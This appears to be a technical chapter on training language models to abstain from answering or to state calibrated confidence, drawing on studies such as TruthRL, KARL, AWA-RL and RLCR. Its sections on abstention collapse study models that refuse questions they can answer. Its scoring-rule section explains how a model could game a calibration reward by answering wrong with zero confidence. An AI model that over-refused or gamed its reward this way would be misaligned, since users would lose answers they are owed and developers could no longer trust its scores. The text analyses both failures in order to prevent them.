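When a question has a known answer, a developer can score an invented date below an honest "I don't know" without using documents. During training, a *three-way reward* gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty. The best policy under this reward follows the answer threshold, t*, but training doesn't always produce that policy. In several experiments, the trained model declined almost every question, including ones it could answer.

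### How a group of responses teaches a model to abstain

Most of these experiments used GRPO, the algorithm behind the binary retrieval-augmented reward, or a close relative. GRPO gives each of the G responses in a group an *advantage*, which compares its reward with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When all responses receive the same reward, each has an advantage of 0.

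*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of two responses to show why the third reward value matters. Suppose the model answers the question about Kalai's birthday once with "I don't know" and once with "3 July".

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-way reward (λ = 1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| "3 July" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

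The binary reward gives −1 to everything except a right answer, so a group with no right answers has no effect on training. In groups that contain a right answer, the reward pushes abstentions and errors down equally. No group pushes abstentions up, and in Wei and colleagues' run with the binary reward, abstentions soon fell to almost zero.

Under the three-way reward, whether training makes abstentions more probable depends on the other answers in the group. If a group of G responses contains R right answers and W wrong ones, its average reward is (R − λW)/G. An abstention earns 0, which beats the average when λW is greater than R, or equivalently when the share of right answers among those given is below λ/(1+λ). This comparison applies the answer threshold to each group's small sample. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions at λ = 1, the average is −0.5 and the abstentions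 become more probable, even though the model got the question right once.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues at Meta and two American universities trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. In one version of the experiment, they paired the questions with search results. Another language model graded the answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with search results. The three-way runs all used λ = 1 but differed in the reward for abstaining.

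| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-way, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, 0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining more than halved the errors and raised the share of right answers, probably because the model got better at using the search results. Per hundred questions, it gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the binary reward. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary-reward model was wrong on nearly all of them.

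Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what the version with a reward of 0 was trained to maximize. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 per hundred questions and wrong answers by 3.6, so the more cautious model is better when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, is above about 1.7.

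The model's abstention behavior also transferred sensibly to grade-school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. It abstained on 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right. A model fine-tuned on "I don't know" labels in the style of R-Tuning abstained on 91.3%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention with a full point on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They blame the fixed labels, which did not reflect what the model learned during training.

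### Raising the penalty

TruthRL kept λ at 1. *Honesty over Accuracy* varied it from 0 to 20, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, was given a logic puzzle in which it had to work out which people on an island always lie and which always tell the truth, or say "I don't know".

At λ = 0, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. At λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%; the remaining 3% or so were errors and badly formatted replies. With λ between 1 and 5, the models abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so they chose fairly well when to abstain.

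Higher penalties made training unstable. At λ = 10, the abstention rate rose sharply to 90% around step 80, then fell to about 40% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle.

That outcome was far from the best available. Declining every puzzle scores 0 under a penalty of 20, while the model trained at λ = 10 scored 0.559 per puzzle under the same penalty. Training with the larger penalty therefore failed to find a better policy that a model of the same size could carry out.

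A length limit may have contributed. Replies longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) lost 1.5λ points, and about 40% of replies exceeded the limit at the start of training. At λ = 20, this penalty averages 12 points per reply before counting any other errors, and answering "I don't know" is the quickest way to shorten a reply.

The paper also suggests asking the model again whenever it abstains, because another attempt may find the solution. With up to 64 attempts, the λ = 1 model's right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, its errors rose by about 4 points to about 7%, and its abstentions almost disappeared. Right answers rose by nearly four times as much as errors, so retrying is worthwhile only if λ is below about 4. Retries can undo much of the caution that a model learns from being trained to abstain.

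### Changing the reward for abstaining

Jha and colleagues kept λ at 1 and varied r, the reward for abstaining, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice medical questions. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
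| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues recommend abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3. The larger model, Qwen, worked across that range, but the smaller one, Granite, declined every question at the top of it. The models' accuracy before training may explain the difference. When they had to answer, Granite got 47% right and Qwen 68%. Granite's abstentions rose sharply once the threshold passed its accuracy, whereas Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table. The test was small, though, and Granite abstained on just 7% of questions at a reward of 0 if it had first been trained on R-Tuning labels.

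On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite had the opposite problem. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of them. With eight responses per group, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained.

Fine-tuning on random "I don't know" labels before reinforcement learning solved this exploration problem. However, compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave 31 fewer right answers per hundred problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 4.

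### Abstention collapse

*Abstention collapse* is a training failure in which the model starts declining even questions it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why the KL anchor, which is meant to keep a model near its starting behaviour, does little to prevent this collapse.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. Training changes a through an underlying number v, with a = σ(v), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model's answer would be right with probability q, answering is worth m = (1 + λ)q − λ points on average. The combined push on v from the reward and the anchor is then

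a(1 − a) · [ m − β(v − v₀) ]

where v₀ is the starting model's value and β is the strength of the anchor. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the anchor, and the factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers once in a hundred times, and 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand. The anchor's pull therefore fades along with the reward's.

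This happens because the model learns only from the responses sampled in training. If every response is "I don't know", they all earn 0, and training gives no signal that an answer would have earned more. The anchor also averages over the model's own responses, which are all abstentions, and its total penalty for never answering is small. If the starting model abstained 12% of the time, the penalty is β · ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question with β at 0.01. A model that often answers wrongly can easily lose more than that per question.

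In theory the two terms in the brackets eventually balance, because v − v₀ keeps growing. But in one of Che and colleagues' examples, with β at 0.01, they balance only when the model's probability of answering is about one in ten trillion.

Collapse needs three conditions, and their analysis predicts that it won't happen if any of them is missing:

- *Answering everything loses points on average.* The model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the answer threshold.
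- *Questions affect one another.* When training makes the model less willing to answer questions it gets wrong, it also becomes less willing to answer the rest, and the internal signal that separates them has a limited range.
- *Abstaining is a choice the model makes during training*, not a rule that the developer applies afterwards.

If each question had its own adjustment v, the model would learn to answer the questions where answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, and decline the others. When all questions share one v, a large number of hard questions can lead the model to decline easy ones too.

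To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture in which 80% of the questions were hard for it (15–35% right) and 20% were easy (at least 90% right). They set λ to 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82. The model had to start each response with one of two words, one meaning "answer" and the other "refuse", so the researchers could directly measure its probability of answering.

On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When Che and colleagues forced the model to respond, it still answered correctly 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to abstain on the easy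 ones.

Neither the reward nor the anchor could then reverse the collapse. At the end of training, the reward's push was exactly zero on a fixed set of questions and the anchor's was less than a billionth, compared with 108 for the reward's push in the control run.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and did not recover until somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943. After recovering, the model still had an average probability of only 0.65 of answering the easy questions.

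The reward curve gives little warning that a model is collapsing into declining every question. Suppose the model gets 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones right. It then scores −2.36 points per question if it answers everything, 0 if it declines everything, and about 0.15 if it answers only the easy ones. A collapsing model therefore gains nearly all the available improvement, and its rising reward looks like success. The developer should also track how often the model answers a set of questions that it gets right when forced to answer.

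Deployment errors make collapse more likely, because a training set built from them consists mostly of questions the model gets wrong. At λ = 3, the threshold is 0.75. If the model is right on 25% of the logged errors when asked again, and on 95% of ordinary questions, the developer needs at least five ordinary questions for every two logged errors to bring average accuracy up to 0.75. The ordinary questions have little effect on training while the model answers them all correctly, but they counteract the collapse once it starts declining some of them.

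### How GRPO can erase the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO creates a separate problem once answers become rare. Take a group of 64 responses with one answer and 63 abstentions. If the answer earns r points, the average reward is r/64 and the standard deviation is |r|√63/64. The answer's advantage is therefore

(r − r/64) / (|r|√63/64) = ±√63

or about 7.9, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The size of r cancels out. A wrong answer gets −7.9 whether λ is 1 or 100, so the penalty the developer chose has disappeared.

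This moves the threshold to one half. Suppose λ is 9 and the model would be right 70% of the time. An answer loses 2 points on average, so the model should decline. But the answer's average advantage is 0.7 × 7.9 − 0.3 × 7.9, or about 3.2, so training pushes the model to answer. Without the division, the average advantage would be about −2, matching the average loss.

When groups contain many answers, the division distorts how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from answering, but not the direction of the push. On questions where the model's accuracy is between one half and t*, training makes answering less likely when answers are common in a group and more likely when they are rare. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the probability of answering can settle at around one answer per group, a level set mainly by the group size.

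They trained a small gate on top of a frozen model and confirmed that λ stops mattering. Their full-model runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so this effect can't have caused those collapses. Reinforced Hesitation didn't divide by it either, which may be one reason its results varied so much with λ.

### Testing the remedies

Discarding groups in which every response abstains and sampling new ones doesn't help much. If the model answers once in a thousand times and groups contain eight responses, about 99% of groups are all abstentions. Che and colleagues prove that discarding these groups leaves the average push per generated response unchanged, because each useful group takes so many more responses to find.

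*KARL* proposes changing the reward. It reports that a model trained with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, with 64 questions per batch, soon abstained on everything and stopped learning, a failure it calls the abstention trap. Among the groups of responses from which the model could learn whether to abstain, the most common kind early in training contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups always favour abstaining.

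KARL counts a question as solvable if at least one response in a group is right. Right answers then earn 1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If no response is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a plain binary reward, so that groups with no right answers to those questions can't push the model towards abstaining. The table compares KARL with the three-way reward on Natural Questions.

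| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

*KARL*'s method does better for both models on the paper's combined reliability score. Measured by right answers minus wrong ones, however, it helps Llama slightly and hurts Qwen, and at λ = 3 it does worse for both.

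The definition of "solvable" probably explains the extra errors. In a group of eight where the model nearly always answers, answering gets a higher average reward than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%. Larger groups lower this threshold further. KARL therefore has a low built-in threshold for answering and no λ to raise it.

KARL also doesn't stop the training signal from fading as abstention spreads. If all the responses abstain, they all earn 1 and the group provides no training signal. If only one answers, its advantage is ±√(G − 1), as with the three-way reward. KARL relies on its early stage to prevent excessive abstention, by making the model more willing to answer before abstention can take over. However, when that stage used only the binary reward, abstentions disappeared and never came back.

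Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents to search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. They gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and first tried a fixed reward for abstaining. When that reward was 0.05, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions. Under the threshold rule, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. The same kind of agent learned to answer 49% of questions correctly when trained without an abstention reward.

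Normalisation is a likely explanation. In a group of 16 with eight wrong answers and eight abstentions, rewards of 0 and 0.05 become advantages of −1 and +1. Rewards of 0 and 0.9 would give the same advantages. An untrained agent fails most of its searches, so a tiny bonus for abstaining can affect training as much as a large one.

Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), instead sets the reward for each question at

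1 − p^γ

where p is the agent's success rate on that question before abstention training, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.13 on a question with a 50% success rate and 0.45 on one with a 5% rate. If the agent refuses more often than these rates imply, the reward falls for the whole batch. It approaches −1 if the agent refuses everything, which makes even a wrong answer the better choice.

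This prevented the collapse. Trained from scratch with γ at 0.2, the agent got 46% right and 29% wrong and abstained on the rest, compared with 49% right and 49% wrong without a reward for abstaining. The benefit was much smaller for agents that had first imitated a stronger model's searches. With γ at 1, such an agent scored 29.9 points per hundred questions at λ = 1, compared with 29.7 for one trained with a fixed abstention reward of 0.6.

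AWA-RL fits Che and colleagues' theory better than KARL does, because lowering the reward for abstaining removes one of the conditions for collapse, that answering everything scores worse than declining everything. But the reward has to be lowered early, because once every response in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same amount, however low it is. Zhang and colleagues' refusal rates settled within 20 to 30 steps, so the correction apparently came soon enough. Zhang and colleagues also required a minimum variety in the agent's output, which may have kept some answers in the sample.

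### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues give two reasons why TruthRL avoided this problem. It used λ = 1, so losing the penalty's size changed nothing, and answering everything may not have lost points on its training questions. The published results below allow a rough check of the second reason. Every row comes from training with a three-way reward at λ = 1 and 0 for abstaining, so answering scores better than abstaining only when accuracy is above 50%. Test results from before training stand in for accuracy on the training questions.

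| Model and test | Right among answers given, before | Abstained, after | Right among all questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, medical | 71% | 16% | 65% → 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG with search results | 56% | 32% | 49% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with search results | 53% | 24% | 49% → 57% |
| Granite 2B, medical | 48% | 78% | 45% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG without search results | 47% | 45% | 40% → 39% |
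| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 54% | 39% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG without search results | 39% | 66% | 31% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 83% | 23% → 12% |

The CRAG rows come from TruthRL, the medical rows from Jha and colleagues, and the other two from KARL. A less accurate model should abstain more, so the last column is a better sign of trouble than the abstention rate. None of the three models that started above 50% accuracy lost a large part of its right answers. Below 50%, Granite lost two-thirds and Qwen2.5 lost half on Natural Questions, but Llama lost almost none on CRAG without search results.

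The explanation therefore fits TruthRL's runs with search results but not its runs without them. In the runs without search results, the models probably separated easy questions from hard ones well enough that the hard ones didn't lead them to abstain on the easy ones too. Accuracy below the threshold makes collapse possible but not certain.

TruthRL did collapse when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based check. The trained model got 3.6% of questions wrong and essentially none right, and declined the rest. Rule-based checks tend to reject right answers in unexpected wording, so the model's measured accuracy may well have dropped below one half. Che and colleagues reviewed their own string matching by hand and found that it had wrongly rejected 5% to 13% of all answers to the hard questions. A developer should fix such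 errors in the grader before raising λ, since each wrongly rejected answer receives the full penalty.

The theory has had only limited testing. Che and colleagues chose their mixture of questions to meet the conditions for collapse, used short questions and one family of models, and restricted the first word to two options. They did not test refusals in ordinary sentences. TruthRL's variant and KARL's rerun show near-total abstention with ordinary replies, but neither experiment measured the effects of the reward and the anchor separately, so the cause may have been different. As a remedy, Che and colleagues prefer making the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only afterward.

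## Training a stated confidence and setting the threshold later

Che and colleagues' preferred remedy is to take the decision to abstain out of training. The model gives a *reported confidence* with every answer, which is its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. After deployment, software between the model and the user replaces any answer whose confidence is below the answer threshold with "I don't know". The operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. For example, the operator can show a casual user a birthday that the model gives with 80% confidence, but withhold the same answer from a hospital.

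This also improves the log. The model drafts an answer even when the user never sees it, so the operator can store the withheld answers and check a random sample of them instead of rerunning an old model to get forced answers.

The threshold works as intended only if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, so training has to reward accurate reports of confidence.

### Why honest reports score highest

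The usual reward comes from weather forecasting. Let c be the reported confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score*, in the form that Che and colleagues use, is

1 − (y − c)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores 0.19. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its average score is

1 − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²

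The slope of this quantity as c changes is 2(q − c), which is positive when c is below q and negative when c is above it. The average is therefore highest when c equals q, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. A model that is right 30% of the time averages 0.79 if it reports 30% confidence and 0.43 if it reports 90%.

However, a model can also raise its score by changing q. When it reports its confidence honestly, its average score is 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5 and rises as q moves toward 0 or 1. The table shows this average and the total after adding a reward for each right answer.

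| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With 1 point for a right answer | With 2 points for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

Under the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time gains 0.21 points by giving absurd answers and reporting 0% confidence in them. Questions from a log of deployment errors are especially vulnerable to this strategy, because the model has a less than 50% chance of answering many of them correctly.

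Giving one point for a right answer removes the incentive to get worse, but the total is then 1 + q², which is almost flat near q = 0. Improving from 0% to 5% right adds only 0.0025 points, compared with 0.0525 when a right answer earns two points. Che and colleagues prove that if right answers have any weight above 1, improvement raises the total at every level of accuracy, and they used a weight of 2.

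Some proper scoring rules are unsafe to combine with a correctness reward. The logarithmic score, which gives ln c for a right answer with stated confidence c and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, has no lower limit. If a right answer also earns one point, a model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence averages −0.19, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and states zero confidence scores 0.

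### Training models to write a probability

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the one-point version, minus a constant, in a method they called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. The model wrote an answer, then an analysis of its own uncertainty, then its confidence as a number.

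The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Calibration error is in percentage points. The *ranking score* (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidences would score about 0.5.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Ranking score | Six other tests: right | Calibration error | Ranking score |
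|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The fall in calibration error from 37 points to 3 is consistent with MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, which describes a cut of up to 90%. On tests unlike the training questions, the error roughly halved to 21 points, which is still too high for an operator who needs to distinguish 75% from 90%. Damani and colleagues found that the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

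Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the written analysis. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 37 to 34, whereas the RLCR model's error was 9 even without the analysis.

A model can have a low calibration error and still be poor at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones by confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. Its calibration error fell, but its ranking score did not improve. From an easier set of problems to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. Before training, each of the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can reward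 only the numbers a model produces, so a model that nearly always writes "95%" gets few chances to learn when "30%" would have scored better.

The remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model generates 50 responses to each question, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its right responses get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, which still average 40%. The model learns the confidence figure from every response but the reasoning only from the right ones. The added fine-tuning improved calibration and ranking under five reinforcement learning methods, and accuracy stayed similar.

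Supervised training of confidence can fail too. When Moon tried a simpler version on OLMo 3 7B, two of the three trained copies reported 29% confidence in nearly every answer. Another reason for care is a proof in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) that, in an overconfident model, the changes that raise accuracy fastest work against those that improve calibration fastest.

### One reward for every threshold

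In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching error penalty. The stated threshold hardly affected when the model abstained, and the model abstained too often even at a threshold of zero.

They then had the model report a confidence and averaged the reward over all the thresholds an operator might later choose. For a threshold t, they scaled the rewards so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. If the operator shows every answer with c of at least t, and t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the averages are

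right answer: 2c − c²
wrong answer: −c²

Both equal y − (y − c)², the RLCR reward. A model that maximises this reward therefore performs as well as its information allows at every threshold, so the operator can choose the threshold later.

They also tested a design that doesn't require the model to write its confidence as a number. PPO, the algorithm they used for most of their runs, trains a second network, called a *critic*, to predict the reward. The critic's prediction at the end of a response can serve as the confidence. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

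| Model | Right if it answers everything | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 36.1% | 56.0 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, reported confidence | 39.5% | 17.7 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 6.1 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 16.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 16.0 | 0.71 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise another measure, for which they average over all thresholds and take the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves. One version of their small model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. For a reported confidence, the improvement equals the average confidence on right answers divided by the average on wrong ones, so the small model was about 2.2 times as confident when right and GPT-5 about 1.2 times. The small model was better at telling good answers from bad, but GPT-5 solved far more problems. The older o4-mini also scored higher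 than GPT-5 on this measure, at 0.515.

The skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model trained on mathematics improved its ranking score from 0.56 to 0.70, and its calibration error fell from 82 points to 46. Wu and colleagues compare that calibration error with those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 46 points means it still reported around 50% confidence on average.

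For longer answers, the model stated a confidence for each step, and the lowest one was scored against the final result. This encourages the model to give its lowest confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. The operator can then highlight that step without withholding the rest of the answer.

### Reading confidence from internal states

Che and colleagues tested their two-point reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the kind of question mixture that had caused abstention collapse in that model. Over three runs, coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8 and accuracy from 0.43 to 0.69, while the average squared gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.94.

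These models' confidence came from a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model after it read the question, rather than from anything the models wrote. Che and colleagues attribute the smaller model's remaining caution to this probe, because at the start it led the system to withhold about half the answers to questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time.

Che and colleagues argue that a confidence report avoids the fading training signal behind abstention collapse, because the model produces a report every time. That holds for a probe, which computes a number directly from the model's internal state. But a written number is a choice among words, and Wang, Luo and colleagues show that the training signal for each choice shrinks with its probability, so the model can get stuck writing "95%". A company that rents a model through an interface usually can't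 run a probe, so it may have only the written number.

### Does reported confidence measure truth?

A more basic objection is that the written number may not be an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, answer questions and rate their confidence. He then asked each model whether to commit to its answer, which would go to a user, or to say "I don't know". Reported confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average difference of 0.16 in ranking score. The probability that a model had assigned to its chosen answer showed no such difference on average.

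This pattern could appear even if confidence were a pure but noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict the decision very well if a model commits whenever its confidence is above some level. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median ranking score of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4, a probe of the internal state just after the answer predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, but correctness with a score of only 0.66.

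If Kumaran is right, a threshold on reported confidence withholds answers the model is unlikely to commit to, but lets through any false answer it commits to readily. The evidence is strongest for models that don't reason in writing before answering. For reasoning models, answer probability is a poorer benchmark, and reported confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of seven cases.

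One reply is that Kumaran tested released models without first training their confidence against verified answers. He suggests that current training may reward a confident style. Training against verified answers can tie stated confidence more closely to the truth, as RLCR's rise from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA shows, but it doesn't always, since RLCR didn't improve ranking on Qwen3-8B. Repeating Kumaran's experiment on one model before and after RLCR would test this reply directly.

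An operator could also use a different signal, such as the answer probability or a probe of the model's internal states. On HotpotQA, the probability the ordinarily trained model assigned to its answer had a ranking score of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's, although those probabilities were far too high. A probe may not do better, since the one Kumaran trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66 in Gemma 4. But he probed a released model without training it further, whereas Che and colleagues also trained the model itself with a reward for accurate confidence.

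Kumaran accepts that reported confidence is better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator can use a reported confidence of 90% without knowing why the model reports it, as long as checked answers show how often answers with that confidence are right.

### Recalibrating from verified outcomes

Suppose the operator randomly selects 600 logged answers, 200 at each of three levels of reported confidence, and reviewers check them all.

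| Reported confidence | Right out of 200 | Recalibrated confidence | Average score at λ = 1 | At λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 176 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 85% | 130 | 65% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 80 | 40% | −0.20 | −1.40 |

Before the check, an operator with λ set to 3 would have shown the answers with a stated confidence of 85%, which lose 0.4 points each on average. After the check, the operator shows only the group of answers with the highest stated confidence, or the top two groups if λ is 1, without changing the model's weights.

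When there are many confidence levels, operators fit a curve instead of using separate groups. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and *isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down. The sample has to include withheld answers and can't consist of flagged ones, for the same reasons as in any other audit. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a rule that updates continuously from feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Users' taste for pleasing falsehoods would bias such a rule unless verified outcomes replaced their ratings.

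Recalibration corrects the stated confidences but doesn't change how they rank the answers, apart from ties. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with a model that reports 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours, and no adjustment of the 80% can separate those errors from the right answers. At λ = 3 the operator would show every answer, including the wrong ones that a simple check of the units would have caught.

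Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured both the benefit and the limit. They had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions, then asked it to assess each answer and used the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The last row uses confidence from a *selector* instead, a small set of extra weights trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict which ones are right.

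| Confidence used | Ranking score | Coverage | Wrong, among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Recalibrated with 500 graded answers | 0.78 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Selector, also recalibrated | 0.85 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

With the original confidence, the system scored worse than one that declined every question. Recalibration raised its score slightly above that baseline, mostly by making it withhold far more answers. At the 0.85 threshold it showed only two of 2,000 answers, because hardly any had a recalibrated confidence that high. The selector showed about a fifth of them. Refitting the original confidence on the selector's 8,000 graded answers made almost no difference, because that confidence had no more useful information to extract, whereas a model could improve on it by learning from the questions and answers themselves.

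As in the audits of forced answers, an operator can detect gross overconfidence with 50 labelled answers but needs more to place a threshold precisely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples recovered most of a model's calibration. But in Moon's results at λ = 3, a threshold set with 100 labels did worse than declining every question. A threshold set with 200 did slightly better than declining every question, and increasing the number to 2,540 brought only a small further improvement.

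The checked answers must also come from the same kind of questions the model will face. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at λ = 3 and again did worse than declining every question. Terven and colleagues had the same problem when they moved from trivia to real search queries, where even the selector scored below zero. A new model version also needs a new fit. *SIRF* (2026), a system that screens online content, sets thresholds separately for each model and never transfers them.

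Recalibration is enough when right answers tend to rank above wrong ones and the operator has a few hundred recent, randomly chosen outcomes from the same model and kind of traffic. If the ranking is poor, training a selector is a quicker next step than reinforcement learning. Terven and colleagues trained three selectors in under two hours, while their twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours and gave no consistent gain. Either way, the operator should set aside some checked answers and use them to compare the old and new scores at the λ in use, because Dey and colleagues found that more accurate probabilities did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

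## Retraining a deployed model again and again

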